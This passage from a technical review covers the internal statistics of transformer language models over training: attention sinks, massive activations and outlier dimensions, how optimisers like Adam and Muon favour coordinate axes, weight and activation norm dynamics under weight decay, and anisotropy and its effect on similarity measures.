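| Change to the 7B model | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Second RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
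| RMSNorm on each block's output, and otherwise only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Learned gate on attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Loss computed only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Normalising each block's output limits how much one block can add to the stream, so the spikes shrink but the sinks stay. Dynamic Tanh squashes each coordinate separately, so a large coordinate can't shrink the others, but models still form sinks by other means. A gate multiplies the attention output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token, so the model can turn a head down directly. Models with a gate form few sinks or spikes. When the loss covered only later positions, the sinks mostly disappeared but the largest activation grew tenfold. Sun and colleagues infer that sinks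 mainly help with short-range prediction, because a head can ignore distant text by attending to the first token.

The arrangement with a largest activation of 92 closely resembles OLMo 2's, which normalises block outputs, queries and keys. OLMo 2 checkpoints may therefore have much smaller massive activations than Pythia's, although nobody seems to have measured them over the course of training. Training length also matters. A separate run on 200 billion tokens ended with a largest activation of 1,848, about half the value at 100 billion, while the share of heads with a sink rose to 63%.

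### How one large coordinate shrinks the others

Outlier dimensions are large on nearly every token, so a block that amplifies one rare direction can't explain them. Qiu and colleagues propose that they serve to rescale the rest of the vector. RMSNorm divides all coordinates by the same number, and a large coordinate raises that number, so all the others shrink. The learned gain then almost removes the large coordinate. In one of their models, the outlier was coordinate 304, and its gain fell as low as 0.004, while most other gains stayed near 1. The coordinate therefore affects the next block almost entirely through the division.

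They also derive how strong this effect can be. Let r be the outlier's share of the vector's length, |h_k| / ‖h‖. Let g be the largest gain and εg the outlier's own gain. The root mean square of the normalised vector is then at most

g · √(1 − r² + ε²r²).

With g = 1 and ε = 0.004, the limit is 0.8 when r is 0.6, and about 0.31 when r is 0.95. By changing the size of one coordinate, a model can set how strongly everything else reaches the next block for each token. A linear probe on the raw stream has no such gain, so it receives the outlier's full value unless its own weights or standardisation reduce it.

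Qiu and colleagues tested the idea on models of 2 billion parameters, each trained on 120 billion tokens.

| Change to the 2B model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Clip activations at 100 | training diverged | – |
| Clip activations at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clip at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
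| Gated attention, learned scaling before RMSNorm | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and gated normalisation | 430 | 1.951 |

Clipping activations at 100 makes the standard model diverge, and clipping them at 1,000 raises its loss by 0.006. With gated attention, the model finishes training even when activations are clipped at 10, and clipping raises its loss by 0.003. The instability therefore seems to come mostly from attention, which uses massive activations to form sinks.

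Gated normalisation does the rescaling explicitly, using a small learned network that multiplies each coordinate by a number between 0 and 1 after RMSNorm. Together with gated attention, it cuts the largest activation from 6,000 to 430 and lowers the loss slightly. Learned scaling before RMSNorm instead moves the outlier into the weights. In a larger model with this change, the scale for coordinate 1326 reached 7.19 and its gain fell to 0.06, so the large value appeared only inside the normalisation step.

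Most of these differences in loss are a few thousandths, and the table has one run per setting, so the ranking of the gated variants is uncertain. The divergence under clipping is much stronger evidence. Gating also helped in a larger, 24-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, where adding gated normalisation to gated attention raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 54.8. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why training needs this rescaling.

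In the larger model without gated normalisation, outliers grew quickly early in training, then shrank gradually as the learning rate fell. With gated normalisation, they stayed small throughout. Outlier size may therefore differ between checkpoints taken before and after a drop in learning rate, for reasons unrelated to any particular concept.

The same account explains why GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next have outlier dimensions but no massive activations. GPT-OSS has built-in sinks and Qwen3-Next has an attention gate, so there is little need for their heads to turn a real token into a sink, but their RMSNorm layers still rescale activations. Qiu and colleagues also replaced softmax attention with linear attention, which doesn't force the weights to sum to 1. The largest activation fell to 510 and the massive activations disappeared, but the outlier dimensions persisted.

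### Whether a model needs its outliers

Sun and colleagues conclude that developers can suppress massive activations without a measurable loss in performance. Qiu and colleagues conclude that removing outliers harms the model unless something else takes over their function. These conclusions are mostly compatible, because clipping removes large values without giving the model a substitute, whereas a gate, or an extra normalisation step with its own learned gains, may supply one. Both groups found that gated attention reduces spikes without hurting performance.

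They also measured different things. Sun and colleagues recorded only the largest activation, and a model can have a small maximum and still have outlier dimensions. Qwen3-Next has one even though its largest activation is 38.5, less than half the smallest maximum in the 7B experiments. Sun and colleagues' models may still have rescaled through outlier dimensions, so their results don't show whether a model needs them.

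The two groups got different results with Dynamic Tanh, which did not hurt the 7B model but raised the 2B model's loss from 1.964 to 2.216. The most likely reason is the learning rate. Qiu and colleagues trained their baseline at a peak rate of 0.0043, but their Dynamic Tanh model diverged at 0.001 and converged only at 0.0005. Sun and colleagues used 0.0003 for both their baseline and their Dynamic Tanh model. Dynamic Tanh may work well enough at low learning rates but prevent the use of the higher rates that helped the 2B baseline. However, the models also differed in size and data, and neither group tested the other's settings.

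Rounding could also hide a small increase in loss in the 7B results. Sun and colleagues report perplexity to one decimal place, and at a perplexity of 10, a step of 0.1 corresponds to a difference of about 0.01 in loss. Clipping at 1,000 raised the 2B model's loss by 0.006, an increase smaller than that step.

### Token frequency, and networks that process no words

Outlier dimensions may also reflect word frequency in the training data, where a few words are thousands of times more common than most others. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) studied BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, each of which has two outlier dimensions. In some layers, the size of these coordinates on a token correlates strongly with the token's frequency in the pretraining text. Disabling both outliers in BERT stopped its heads from concentrating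 their attention on special tokens and punctuation. The researchers found no outliers in a protein model and an audio model, and suggest that the reason may be these models' small vocabularies of 30 to 40 symbols.

The correlation doesn't establish that frequency causes the outliers, and in BERT it matches the damage from removal well for only one of the two outlier coordinates. For coordinate 381, the correlation peaks in the middle layers, where removing the coordinate also does the most damage. For coordinate 308, it peaks in the early layers, but removal does the most damage near the end. Puccetti and colleagues also found outliers in an image model, which has no vocabulary. Removing two coordinates lowered its accuracy on a 100-class image test from 92.5% to 84.9%.

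Decoder models provide more direct evidence that frequency matters. Macocco and colleagues found that when Pythia 12B predicts a very common word, its 36 last-layer outlier dimensions add about as much to the word's score as the other 5,084 dimensions combined. Removing the outliers makes most of their models predict common words less often. The same kind of intervention had the opposite effect in BERT. The two studies used different types of model and different definitions of an outlier, so it isn't clear which difference explains the reversal.

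Pythia 12B already predicted words like "the" and "and" far too often at step 500, when it had only one outlier dimension. The preference for common words therefore came first, and the outlier dimensions took it over later. Frequency can explain what these dimensions do in some models, but not why a model puts a constant preference into a few coordinates when a direction spread across all of them could do the same job.

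Massive activations also appear in image networks that don't use attention. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues found them in a small network trained on handwritten digits and in a standard image classifier. They propose that large values protect a network against small changes to its input. In a simple network, a neuron with weights w and bias b switches on or off where w · x + b = 0, and the input x lies at a distance of |w · x + b| / ‖w‖ from that boundary. A very large coordinate in x usually increases this distance, so a small change is less likely to move x across the boundary.

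They also zeroed the six largest activations in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Its accuracy fell from 41% to 21%, and the share of its predictions that survived an adversarial change to the embeddings fell from 6.6% to 1.0%. Zeroing six random activations had little effect. The large activations provide only slight protection, since few of the intact model's predictions survived either. Part of the drop may also come from general damage to the model.

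### Adam and the coordinate axes

Outliers line up with single coordinates, so something in training must favour the axes. If training treated all directions alike, a large shared direction would be spread across all d coordinates, with about 1/√d of its length on each. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier dimensions out of 1,280.

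"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" measures the effect with kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. The coordinates of a vector in a random direction closely follow a bell curve, so a much higher value suggests that the axes differ from other directions. The paper first replaces LayerNorm with an RMSNorm that treats all directions alike, and the outliers remain. It then randomly rotates a trained model's weights, and the loss barely changes, which is evidence against the idea that rounding errors in the arithmetic favour the axes.

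Researchers then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the blocks. The kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3, the value for a normal distribution, but activations still had heavy tails in the coordinates where the blocks compute. When every read from the stream and every write to it had its own rotation, the heavy tails nearly vanished everywhere. Both models reached about the same loss as the original. Outliers thus seem to form when all layers store their weights in the same coordinates. The researchers tentatively attributed this to Adam, the optimiser developers most often use to update the weights.

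Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides that weight's step by the square root of the average. Suppose two weights have gradients of 10 and 0.1. Plain gradient descent (SGD) moves the first 100 times as far as the second, while Adam's first step moves both by the same amount. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradients become about 7.1 and 7.0, and Adam again takes equal steps. Converted back to the original coordinates, that step moves only the first weight. SGD makes the same move in both cases, so unlike Adam it has no preferred axes. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* uses this difference to explain the outliers.

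Later experiments support this view. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) compared optimisers and found outliers in models trained with those that keep running averages of the gradients or of their squares. It then introduced OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before computing the averages. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), OrthoAdam cut the kurtosis of the activations from 1,657 to 3.1.

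*S2D* (2026), a paper on making models easier to compress, sums up earlier work in the same way, reporting that kurtosis climbs more than 100 above the bell-curve value under Adam but stays much lower under SGD. *S2D* concludes that the size of outliers is an avoidable by-product of the optimiser.

This may be compatible with the finding that models need outliers for rescaling, because RMSNorm divides by the length of the whole vector, and rotating a vector doesn't change its length. A model without outlier coordinates could still have a large component along one direction that is shared by all tokens and spread over many coordinates. This component wouldn't show up in kurtosis, but it would still affect probes and steering vectors.

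Adam is also unlikely to be the whole cause. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reduced outliers in models with 130 million parameters without changing the optimiser, by scaling down what each block adds to the residual stream. Removing Adam's preference for the axes can hurt performance. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that some random rotations of the weights make Adam perform worse, while others preserve or improve its performance.

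The axes matter for ordinary coordinates too. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models by matching each coordinate of one model to the coordinate of another that responded most similarly to 627 sentences. The average correlation between matched coordinates was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but it appeared in all 12 comparisons. Individual coordinates therefore have some meaning that recurs between models, although the study doesn't test whether the optimiser is responsible.

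### Whether Muon changes the picture

Some recent developers have replaced Adam with Muon for most of a model's weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models pretrained with it. Muon works on a whole weight matrix at once. It accumulates the gradients in a matrix M and, as *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains, rescales M along its singular directions, which comes to

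(MMᵀ)^(−1/2) M.

Rotating the momentum matrix M by R changes Muon's update from (MMᵀ)^(−1/2) M to R(MMᵀ)^(−1/2) M. This is the same update rotated by R, so Muon has no preferred axes. But Adam usually still trains the embeddings, which write directly into the residual stream, so it could introduce a preference for particular axes there.

Muon appears to shrink outliers without removing them. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) compared several optimisers and found that Muon gave the lowest largest-to-median ratios. Raising the learning rate increased the ratio for every optimiser, so a comparison at a single learning rate could mislead. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* reports that Muon alone is not enough to remove outliers, but that Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, which includes Muon, produced a 1.4-billion-parameter model without extreme activations after training on 1 trillion tokens.

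Evidence from fine-tuning is even weaker. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found lower kurtosis with Muon than with Adam on four of eight benchmarks, and fine-tuning starts from a model whose outliers have already formed. All of these experiments used models much smaller than GLM-5 or DeepSeek-V4, so the growth curves from Pythia and the 2024 OLMo models may not describe models pretrained with Muon.

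Changes to attention can also reduce outliers, regardless of the optimiser. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) studied models whose layers also attend to the outputs of earlier layers, and replaced softmax with a version that lets a head leave part of its attention weight unassigned. The full method cut average kurtosis by 96% and the largest activation by 82% across three models.

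## How the typical size of activations changes over training

Outliers occupy only a few coordinates of the residual stream, but the hundreds or thousands of other coordinates also change size during pretraining. They grow in some models, shrink in others, and sometimes do both in turn. The standard measure of their size is the activation norm, which is the Euclidean length of an activation vector, averaged over many tokens. Researchers more often track the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), which they can compute without running the model on any text. The two norms are related, but one can grow while the other shrinks.

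### Why training barely constrains the overall size

Rescaling a model's weights can make its activations larger without changing its predictions. For example, in a model that normalises the input to every block, we could multiply the embedding matrix by 10, along with the last matrix in each attention and MLP block and any bias added after that matrix. Every vector added to the residual stream would then be ten times longer, and so would the stream itself at every layer. Normalisation removes this factor before each block and before the final output step, so the predictions stay exactly the same, provided the model does not reuse the embedding matrix to compute its output. But a probe threshold or steering strength fitted to the original model would no longer suit the rescaled copy.

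Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Multipliers*, found that this freedom can let activation sizes drift during training. They attached learned scaling factors to a model's weight matrices and did not apply weight decay (the usual shrinking of weights at each step) to these factors. The blocks' outputs kept growing, and training eventually diverged or produced invalid numbers. Applying a small weight decay to the factors stopped the drift.

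However, the size of the residual stream does affect how the model learns. McClendon and colleagues point out that normalisation divides the gradient by the size of its input, so weights that write to a larger stream receive smaller gradients.

### Why gradient steps lengthen weights and weight decay shortens them

Put all the weights that write to the stream into one long vector w. Because rescaling them together changes no prediction, the loss satisfies L(cw) = L(w) for every positive c. Differentiating both sides with respect to c, and then setting c to 1, gives

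w · ∇L(w) = 0.

The gradient is therefore at right angles to the weights. After one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the squared length is

‖w − η∇L‖² = ‖w‖² − 2η w · ∇L + η²‖∇L‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖∇L‖².

*Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) states that each gradient step increases the squared length of any weights whose scale has no effect on the loss, whatever the model is learning. For example, if w = (3, 4) and η∇L = (0.4, −0.3), the new weights are (2.6, 4.3), and the squared length rises from 25 to 25.25. The result also applies to a single matrix directly followed by a normaliser, such as the query and key matrices in OLMo 2.

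Doubling the length of the weight vector w halves its gradient, so as w gets longer, each step adds less length and turns w by a smaller angle.

Modern optimisers follow this rule only roughly. Adam's first step moves every weight by the same amount, so with weights (4, 3) and gradient (0.3, −0.4), a step of 0.1 gives (3.9, 3.1). This shortens the weights, reducing their squared length from 25 to 24.82. Momentum also stops the update from being at a right angle to the weights, because it mixes in gradients from earlier weights. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the training runs it analysed, the update soon settled into pointing partly along the weights, which lengthens them further.

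Weight decay opposes this growth. At each step it multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ sets its strength. It removes more length from long weights than from short ones, so growth and decay eventually balance. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, worked out where this happens when random noise between batches dominates the updates. For AdamW, the version of Adam with this kind of weight decay, a vector of C weights settles at a length of about

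‖w‖ ≈ √(ηC / 2λ).

With 1,000 weights, λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001, the length of the weight vector settles at about 2.2. At a tenth of that learning rate, it settles at about 0.7. Each step closes a fraction of about 2ηλ of the remaining gap in squared length, so adjusting takes roughly 5,000 steps at the higher rate and 50,000 at the lower one. The length can therefore lag well behind a falling learning rate.

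The formula has no term for the text that the model reads. Velikanov and colleagues tested this by replacing the gradients of a model's output matrix with random numbers, keeping the same learning rates and weight decay. The simulated matrix's length followed the real one's exactly under strong weight decay and closely under weak decay.

Developers usually raise the learning rate briefly at the start of training and lower it towards the end, so the formula predicts that weights grow and then shrink. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports this pattern for the query, key and value matrices of a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW. Without weight decay, the weights kept growing. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) reproduced the late shrinking in a simple simulation without a language model.

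The most direct evidence for activations comes from an experiment by McClendon and colleagues on their 51-million-parameter model. Starting from a checkpoint near the peak of the median activation, they continued training under different settings. Without weight decay, the median kept rising. With weight decay, it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% at a decreasing one. Weight decay therefore caused the decline, and lowering the learning rate made it larger. But most of the study's measurements come from the sink token, so ordinary tokens may behave differently.

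The same experiments also show that weight norms are an unreliable substitute for activation norms. As the largest activation declined, the norm of the weights that write it grew from 10.8 to 11.5. McClendon and colleagues did not find out why the activation shrank while these weights grew.

### T5's weights grew, OLMo's shrank and Pythia's did both

The best-known evidence for growth comes from *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, in which Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) measured 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a 220-million-parameter Google model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. The length of the encoder's weights, excluding embeddings, grew in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, and grew faster in later layers.

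The derivation above can account for that shape. If each step is at right angles to the weights and has roughly constant length, the squared length of the weights grows by roughly the same amount each time, so their length grows as √t. In T5, the cosine between step and weights rose to about 0.15 early in training and then fell to nearly 0, and the step length increased only slowly.

Merrill and colleagues also trained 38-million-parameter models on two small text collections, some with normalisation before the blocks and others with it after. The weights grew in every model. In a separate test, strong weight decay prevented this growth, but the common setting of λ = 0.01 did not. That test lasted only one pass through a small collection, so it is weak evidence about the end of a long run.

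In 2024, Merrill repeated the measurement on the July 2024 version of OLMo 7B and found that the norm of its weight matrices, again without embeddings, instead fell throughout pretraining. Merrill also measured activation norms on the same 500 documents used for the outlier measurements. These norms fell in every layer except the last, where they leveled off, even as a few outlier coordinates grew.

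Merrill suggests that the last layer behaves differently because its norm affects how confident the model's predictions are. This is doubtful, since OLMo normalises the residual stream before computing its output, which removes the norm.

Conjecture's study of Pythia found a third pattern, in which the norms of the MLP weights rose quickly, peaked between steps 20,000 and 40,000, and then declined. The decline was smaller in larger models, and in the 1.3B model the curve looked more like a plateau. The norm of the embedding matrix also rose quickly and then slowly shrank. The attention weights varied much more from block to block.

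Conjecture attributes the decline in the weights to weight decay and suggests that the model may compensate with larger LayerNorm gains, which developers usually exempt from decay. The gains did increase in most later layers, but Conjecture did not test the idea. If it is right, the larger gains offset part of the decline, and that part need not make the blocks' outputs smaller.

Merrill lists weight decay, learning-rate schedule, optimiser and model size as possible reasons why OLMo differs from T5. Weight decay and the schedule are the most likely, since both appear in the balance formula, but nobody seems to have varied them one at a time in models of this size. OLMo is the most useful of the three cases for predicting what happens to a probe or a steering vector, because Merrill measured typical activations directly, whereas the T5 study covered only weights and Conjecture tracked the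 largest activation in Pythia.

Newer model releases have added more curves of weight size than of activation size. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) released a model with a checkpoint every 100 steps. The norms of its query and key matrices stopped growing after roughly 120 to 180 billion tokens, while those of its value matrices kept growing. The norm of the output matrix peaked near 100 billion tokens and then shrank. OPEN-1B normalises queries and keys without a learned gain, so the norms of the query and key matrices don't affect its predictions, and a balance between growth and decay would make them level off in this way. OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus also have public checkpoints, but there seem to be no published curves of their typical activation size.

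### Growth over depth and growth over training

"Activation norms grow" can also mean that norms increase with depth, from layer to layer within one checkpoint. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that, across the layers it analysed in three finished models, the norm increased by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma 2 2B and 4.4 in Qwen3 8B.

Growth over depth follows from the way each layer adds to the stream. Adding an update u to the stream h gives

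‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h · u + ‖u‖².

A layer's update u lengthens the residual stream h unless u points far enough against h. If the updates have equal length and are at right angles to the stream, the stream's length grows with the square root of the number of layers. If equal-length updates all point the same way as the stream, its length grows linearly. If they point the same way but each is proportional to the stream's current length, it grows exponentially. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that growth across layers can be nearly linear early in training, when the layers' outputs point in much the same direction as the embedding.

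Differences between the layers of a finished model are poor evidence of how any one layer changed during pretraining. At each checkpoint of OLMo 7B, later layers had larger activation norms than earlier ones, but the norm of nearly every layer fell from one checkpoint to the next. The relationship between norm and depth also changes during training. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models of *Progressive Residual Warmup for Language Model Pretraining* (2026), norms came to rise exponentially with depth within the first 20,000 steps. When the researchers delayed the contribution of the deeper blocks, the rise was gentler and closer to linear.

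Some developers now limit the growth by design. The model in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) divides the sum of the first n block outputs by √n. In recursive form, where u_n is the output of the n-th block, this is

h_n = √((n − 1)/n) · h_(n−1) + u_n / √n.

If the block outputs have similar lengths and are at right angles to each other, the residual stream keeps the same length at every depth. That length can still change during training, because the model normalises each block's output and then applies a learned gain.

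### When one coordinate dominates the norm

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates, so a single large coordinate can hide what happens to all the others. Suppose a vector has 1,024 coordinates, one equal to 300 and the rest equal to 1. If the large coordinate has grown to 330 by a later checkpoint and the others have halved, the norm still rises from about 302 to 330.

| Summary | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Change |
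|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 301.7 | 330.4 | +10% |
| Average absolute value | 1.29 | 0.82 | −36% |
| Median absolute value | 1.0 | 0.5 | −50% |
| Norm without the largest coordinate | 32.0 | 16.0 | −50% |

An activation's norm can grow by a tenth while 1,023 of its 1,024 coordinates shrink by half, if the remaining coordinate is large and grows. At the end of Pythia 410M's training, three coordinates hold 99% of the sink token's squared norm, so a norm curve for that token almost entirely reflects those three coordinates.

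Averaging over tokens causes a similar problem, since a massive activation on the first token can raise the average norm far above that of a typical vector. Outlier dimensions add to the norm of nearly every token. The norm fell in OLMo's early layers even though the outliers there grew, so the ordinary coordinates must have shrunk enough to outweigh that growth.

A study of typical activation size should report the median absolute value, or the norm without outlier coordinates, and should treat the first token separately. If it excludes outliers, it should exclude the same coordinates at every checkpoint. Outlier dimensions come and go during training, so choosing them again at each checkpoint would mix changes in size with changes in which coordinates the norm includes.

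## Anisotropy: how activations come to share a common direction

In most trained language models, the activations of two unrelated tokens point in much the same direction. Researchers call this anisotropy, and they call activations isotropic when they spread evenly over all directions. They measure anisotropy by averaging the cosine similarity (the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths) between the activations of random pairs of tokens. The average is near 0 when the activations share no direction and near 1 when nearly all of them point the same way.

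### How the average cosine depends on the mean vector

We can write the activation of token i as h_i = μ + r_i, where μ is the mean over all tokens and r_i is the part specific to that token. Let m be the length of μ, and let s² be the average squared length of the token-specific parts. For two tokens drawn independently,

h_i · h_j = m² + μ · r_i + μ · r_j + r_i · r_j.

The last three terms average to zero, because the token-specific parts do. The average squared length of an activation is m² + s². If the activations have similar lengths, the average cosine similarity is therefore about

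c ≈ m² / (m² + s²).

If the mean activation has length m and the token-specific part has length s, the average cosine c between activations is about m²/(m² + s²). This gives 100/200 = 0.5 when m = s = 10, and 900/1,000 = 0.9 when m = 30 and s = 10. Solving for the ratio gives m/s ≈ √(c/(1 − c)), so an average cosine of 0.99 means the mean is about ten times as long as the token-specific part.

When the average cosine c is near 1, it changes little as the mean μ grows. If the length of μ doubles from 30 to 60 while s stays at 10, c rises only from 0.9 to 0.97. RMSNorm does not subtract μ, so the token-specific part's length is about √(1 − c) times that of the normalised vector, or 32% at c = 0.9 and 10% at c = 0.99.

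The formula fails when a few tokens have extremely long activation vectors. Suppose 99 tokens have activations of length 10 that point in unrelated directions, and one token has a massive activation of length 3,000. The mean vector has a length of about 30, three times that of an ordinary token, but the average cosine is close to 0 because nearly every pair is unrelated. Including first tokens in the mean can therefore make ordinary tokens appear to share a direction when they do not.

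### A shared mean, an outlier coordinate and concentrated variance

Researchers use "anisotropy" for a shared mean, for the effect of a few outlier coordinates, and for variance concentrated in a few directions. The table compares three artificial point clouds in 1,000 dimensions. Each combines a token-specific part, which has length 10 and spreads evenly over all coordinates, with another component.

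| Added to every token | Average cosine | After zeroing the largest coordinate | After subtracting the mean | Variance in the widest direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same vector of length 30, spread over all coordinates | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1% |
| The value 30 in one coordinate | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Either 30 or −30 in one coordinate, at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |

The cosine is a sum over coordinates, with coordinate k contributing h_k h′_k / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖), so a single coordinate can dominate it. If one of the 1,000 coordinates is 30 on every token, it accounts for the whole average cosine of 0.9. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, called such coordinates rogue dimensions and showed that a few of them can dominate cosine similarity. Outlier coordinates in language models mostly have averages well away from zero, so they raise the cosine in this way.

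When the coordinate is 30 or −30 at random, half the pairs have a cosine near 0.9 and half near −0.9. The cosines average 0 even though nearly all the vectors lie along one line. Detecting this alignment requires the eigenvalues of the covariance, which the next section covers.

Real models combine these properties differently. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) examined 21 finished models from five families. They averaged the cosine over 5,000 random token pairs and counted how many directions hold 98% of the variance, with a minimum count of 2. They also fine-tuned each model on English examples of five tasks and tested it in other languages to get the transfer score in the last column.

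| Model | Coordinates | Average cosine | Directions holding 98% of variance | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 560M | 1,024 | 0.86 | 20 | 0.44 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 4,096 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.60 |
| OPT 6.7B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 3,477 | 0.41 |
| XGLM 4.5B | 2,048 | 0.90 | 1,702 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 2 | 0.67 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 2,048 | 0.99 | 2 | 0.65 |

OPT 6.7B and Qwen3 8B have the same average cosine similarity, but OPT's variance is spread across most of the space, while Qwen3's fits in two directions. Massive activations on a few tokens could produce such low direction counts on their own, since their variance would be much larger than that of ordinary tokens.

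### How the average cosine changes during training

The most direct record comes from *NITP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters from scratch and, at regular intervals, measured the cosine similarity between sampled pairs of last-layer activations from different sentences. Under ordinary next-token training, the average cosine similarity rose steadily throughout. It still rose, but stayed lower, with an added training objective in which the last-layer activation has to predict an early layer's activation for the next token.

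These curves cover only the last layer, so they may not describe the middle layers, where researchers often fit probes and steering vectors. In the finished BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models, Holmström and colleagues found that the average cosine rises quickly over the first layers, stays high for most of the network and drops sharply in the last two layers.

The evidence for the middle layers is indirect. Holmström and colleagues studied 59 intermediate checkpoints of BLOOM and SmolLM3. Two measures of how similarly a model represents different languages were already high in the middle layers at the earliest checkpoints, which were at step 1,000 for several BLOOM models and step 40,000 for SmolLM3. They attribute these high values to a build-up of anisotropy. Because the values were already high at the first checkpoints, they are weak evidence of a gradual build-up, and the two measures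 also respond to more than the average cosine.

### Similarity measures that anisotropy inflates

One of those measures is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which researchers use to compare two sets of activations for the same inputs. Let X hold one model's activations for n sentences, one sentence per row, and let Y hold the activations for the same sentences in another language, layer or model. After subtracting the mean of each column,

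CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if sentences that are similar in X are similar in Y to the same degree, and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated.

CKA scores can be inflated when variance is concentrated in a few directions. Holmström and colleagues attribute the inflation to the direction that all activations share, but CKA subtracts each column's mean, so a constant shared vector can't raise the score. Suppose the sentences vary along two directions, and the two languages agree perfectly along one and are unrelated along the other. If both directions have the same variance, CKA is 0.5. If the direction on which they agree has nine times the variance, CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99.

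Massive activations may create such a direction. Holmström and colleagues averaged the activations over each sentence before computing CKA. A first-token value of 2,600 in one coordinate, if included, would add 130 to that coordinate's average in a 20-token sentence and 65 in a 40-token one. Long sentences tend to have long translations, so this average would vary in much the same way in every language, whatever the sentences mean. Nobody appears to have tested this.

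The CKA scores look uninformative. They were between 0.58 and 0.73 for all 21 models, including the OPT models, which trained almost entirely on English, and their rank correlation with the transfer score was 0.14. Average neuron correlation, the other measure that was high from the earliest checkpoints, measures how well each coordinate's values in one language correlate with its values in another. Its correlation with transfer was 0.84, mostly because of differences between model families.

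A shared mean distorts measures that use cosine similarity without centring. Holmström and colleagues tested a score based on how often a token's five nearest neighbours belong to other languages. Subtracting the mean changed the score by 0.003 on average for single tokens. For activations averaged over whole sentences, it changed the score by 0.043 on average and by up to 0.127, with the largest changes in the most anisotropic models.

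Measures that keep only the highest-variance directions can fail more badly. In some layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models, two directions hold 98% of the variance. A linear probe on those two directions identified the language of a text barely better than chance, while a probe on all the remaining directions was 96% to 99% accurate. A concept can therefore stay easy to read even when the highest-variance directions contain almost no information about it.

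Checkpoint comparisons can have the same errors. CKA also stays the same if we rotate one set of activations, so even a score of 1 between two checkpoints doesn't guarantee that a frozen probe still works.

### The output matrix and an anomalous Pythia checkpoint

A common direction also develops in the output matrix, which has one row w_v for each token v in the vocabulary. The model scores v as a possible next token by the dot product h · w_v, where h is the last activation after normalisation. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tracked this matrix across 32 checkpoints of each of four models, three Pythia models and OLMo 2 7B. In Pythia 1B, Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 2 7B, the mean row grew during training and came to dominate the matrix, which raised the average cosine between rows. Subtracting the mean row removed the effect.

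This growth can give the rows a shared direction without directly affecting predictions. Adding the same vector u to every row changes every token's score by h · u, and softmax gives the same probabilities when all scores change equally.

Pythia 1B's public checkpoint at step 116,000 is out of line with its neighbours. He et al. fitted a single set of directions to the model's output matrix at all 32 checkpoints and rebuilt each row from a small number of them. This reproduced 86% of the variance overall but only about 76% at step 116,000. They also interpolated between steps 102,000 and 116,000 to estimate the matrix at step 113,000, which they had left out of the fit. The estimate recovered only 36% of the variance. No particular group of tokens accounts for the poorer fit at step 116,000.

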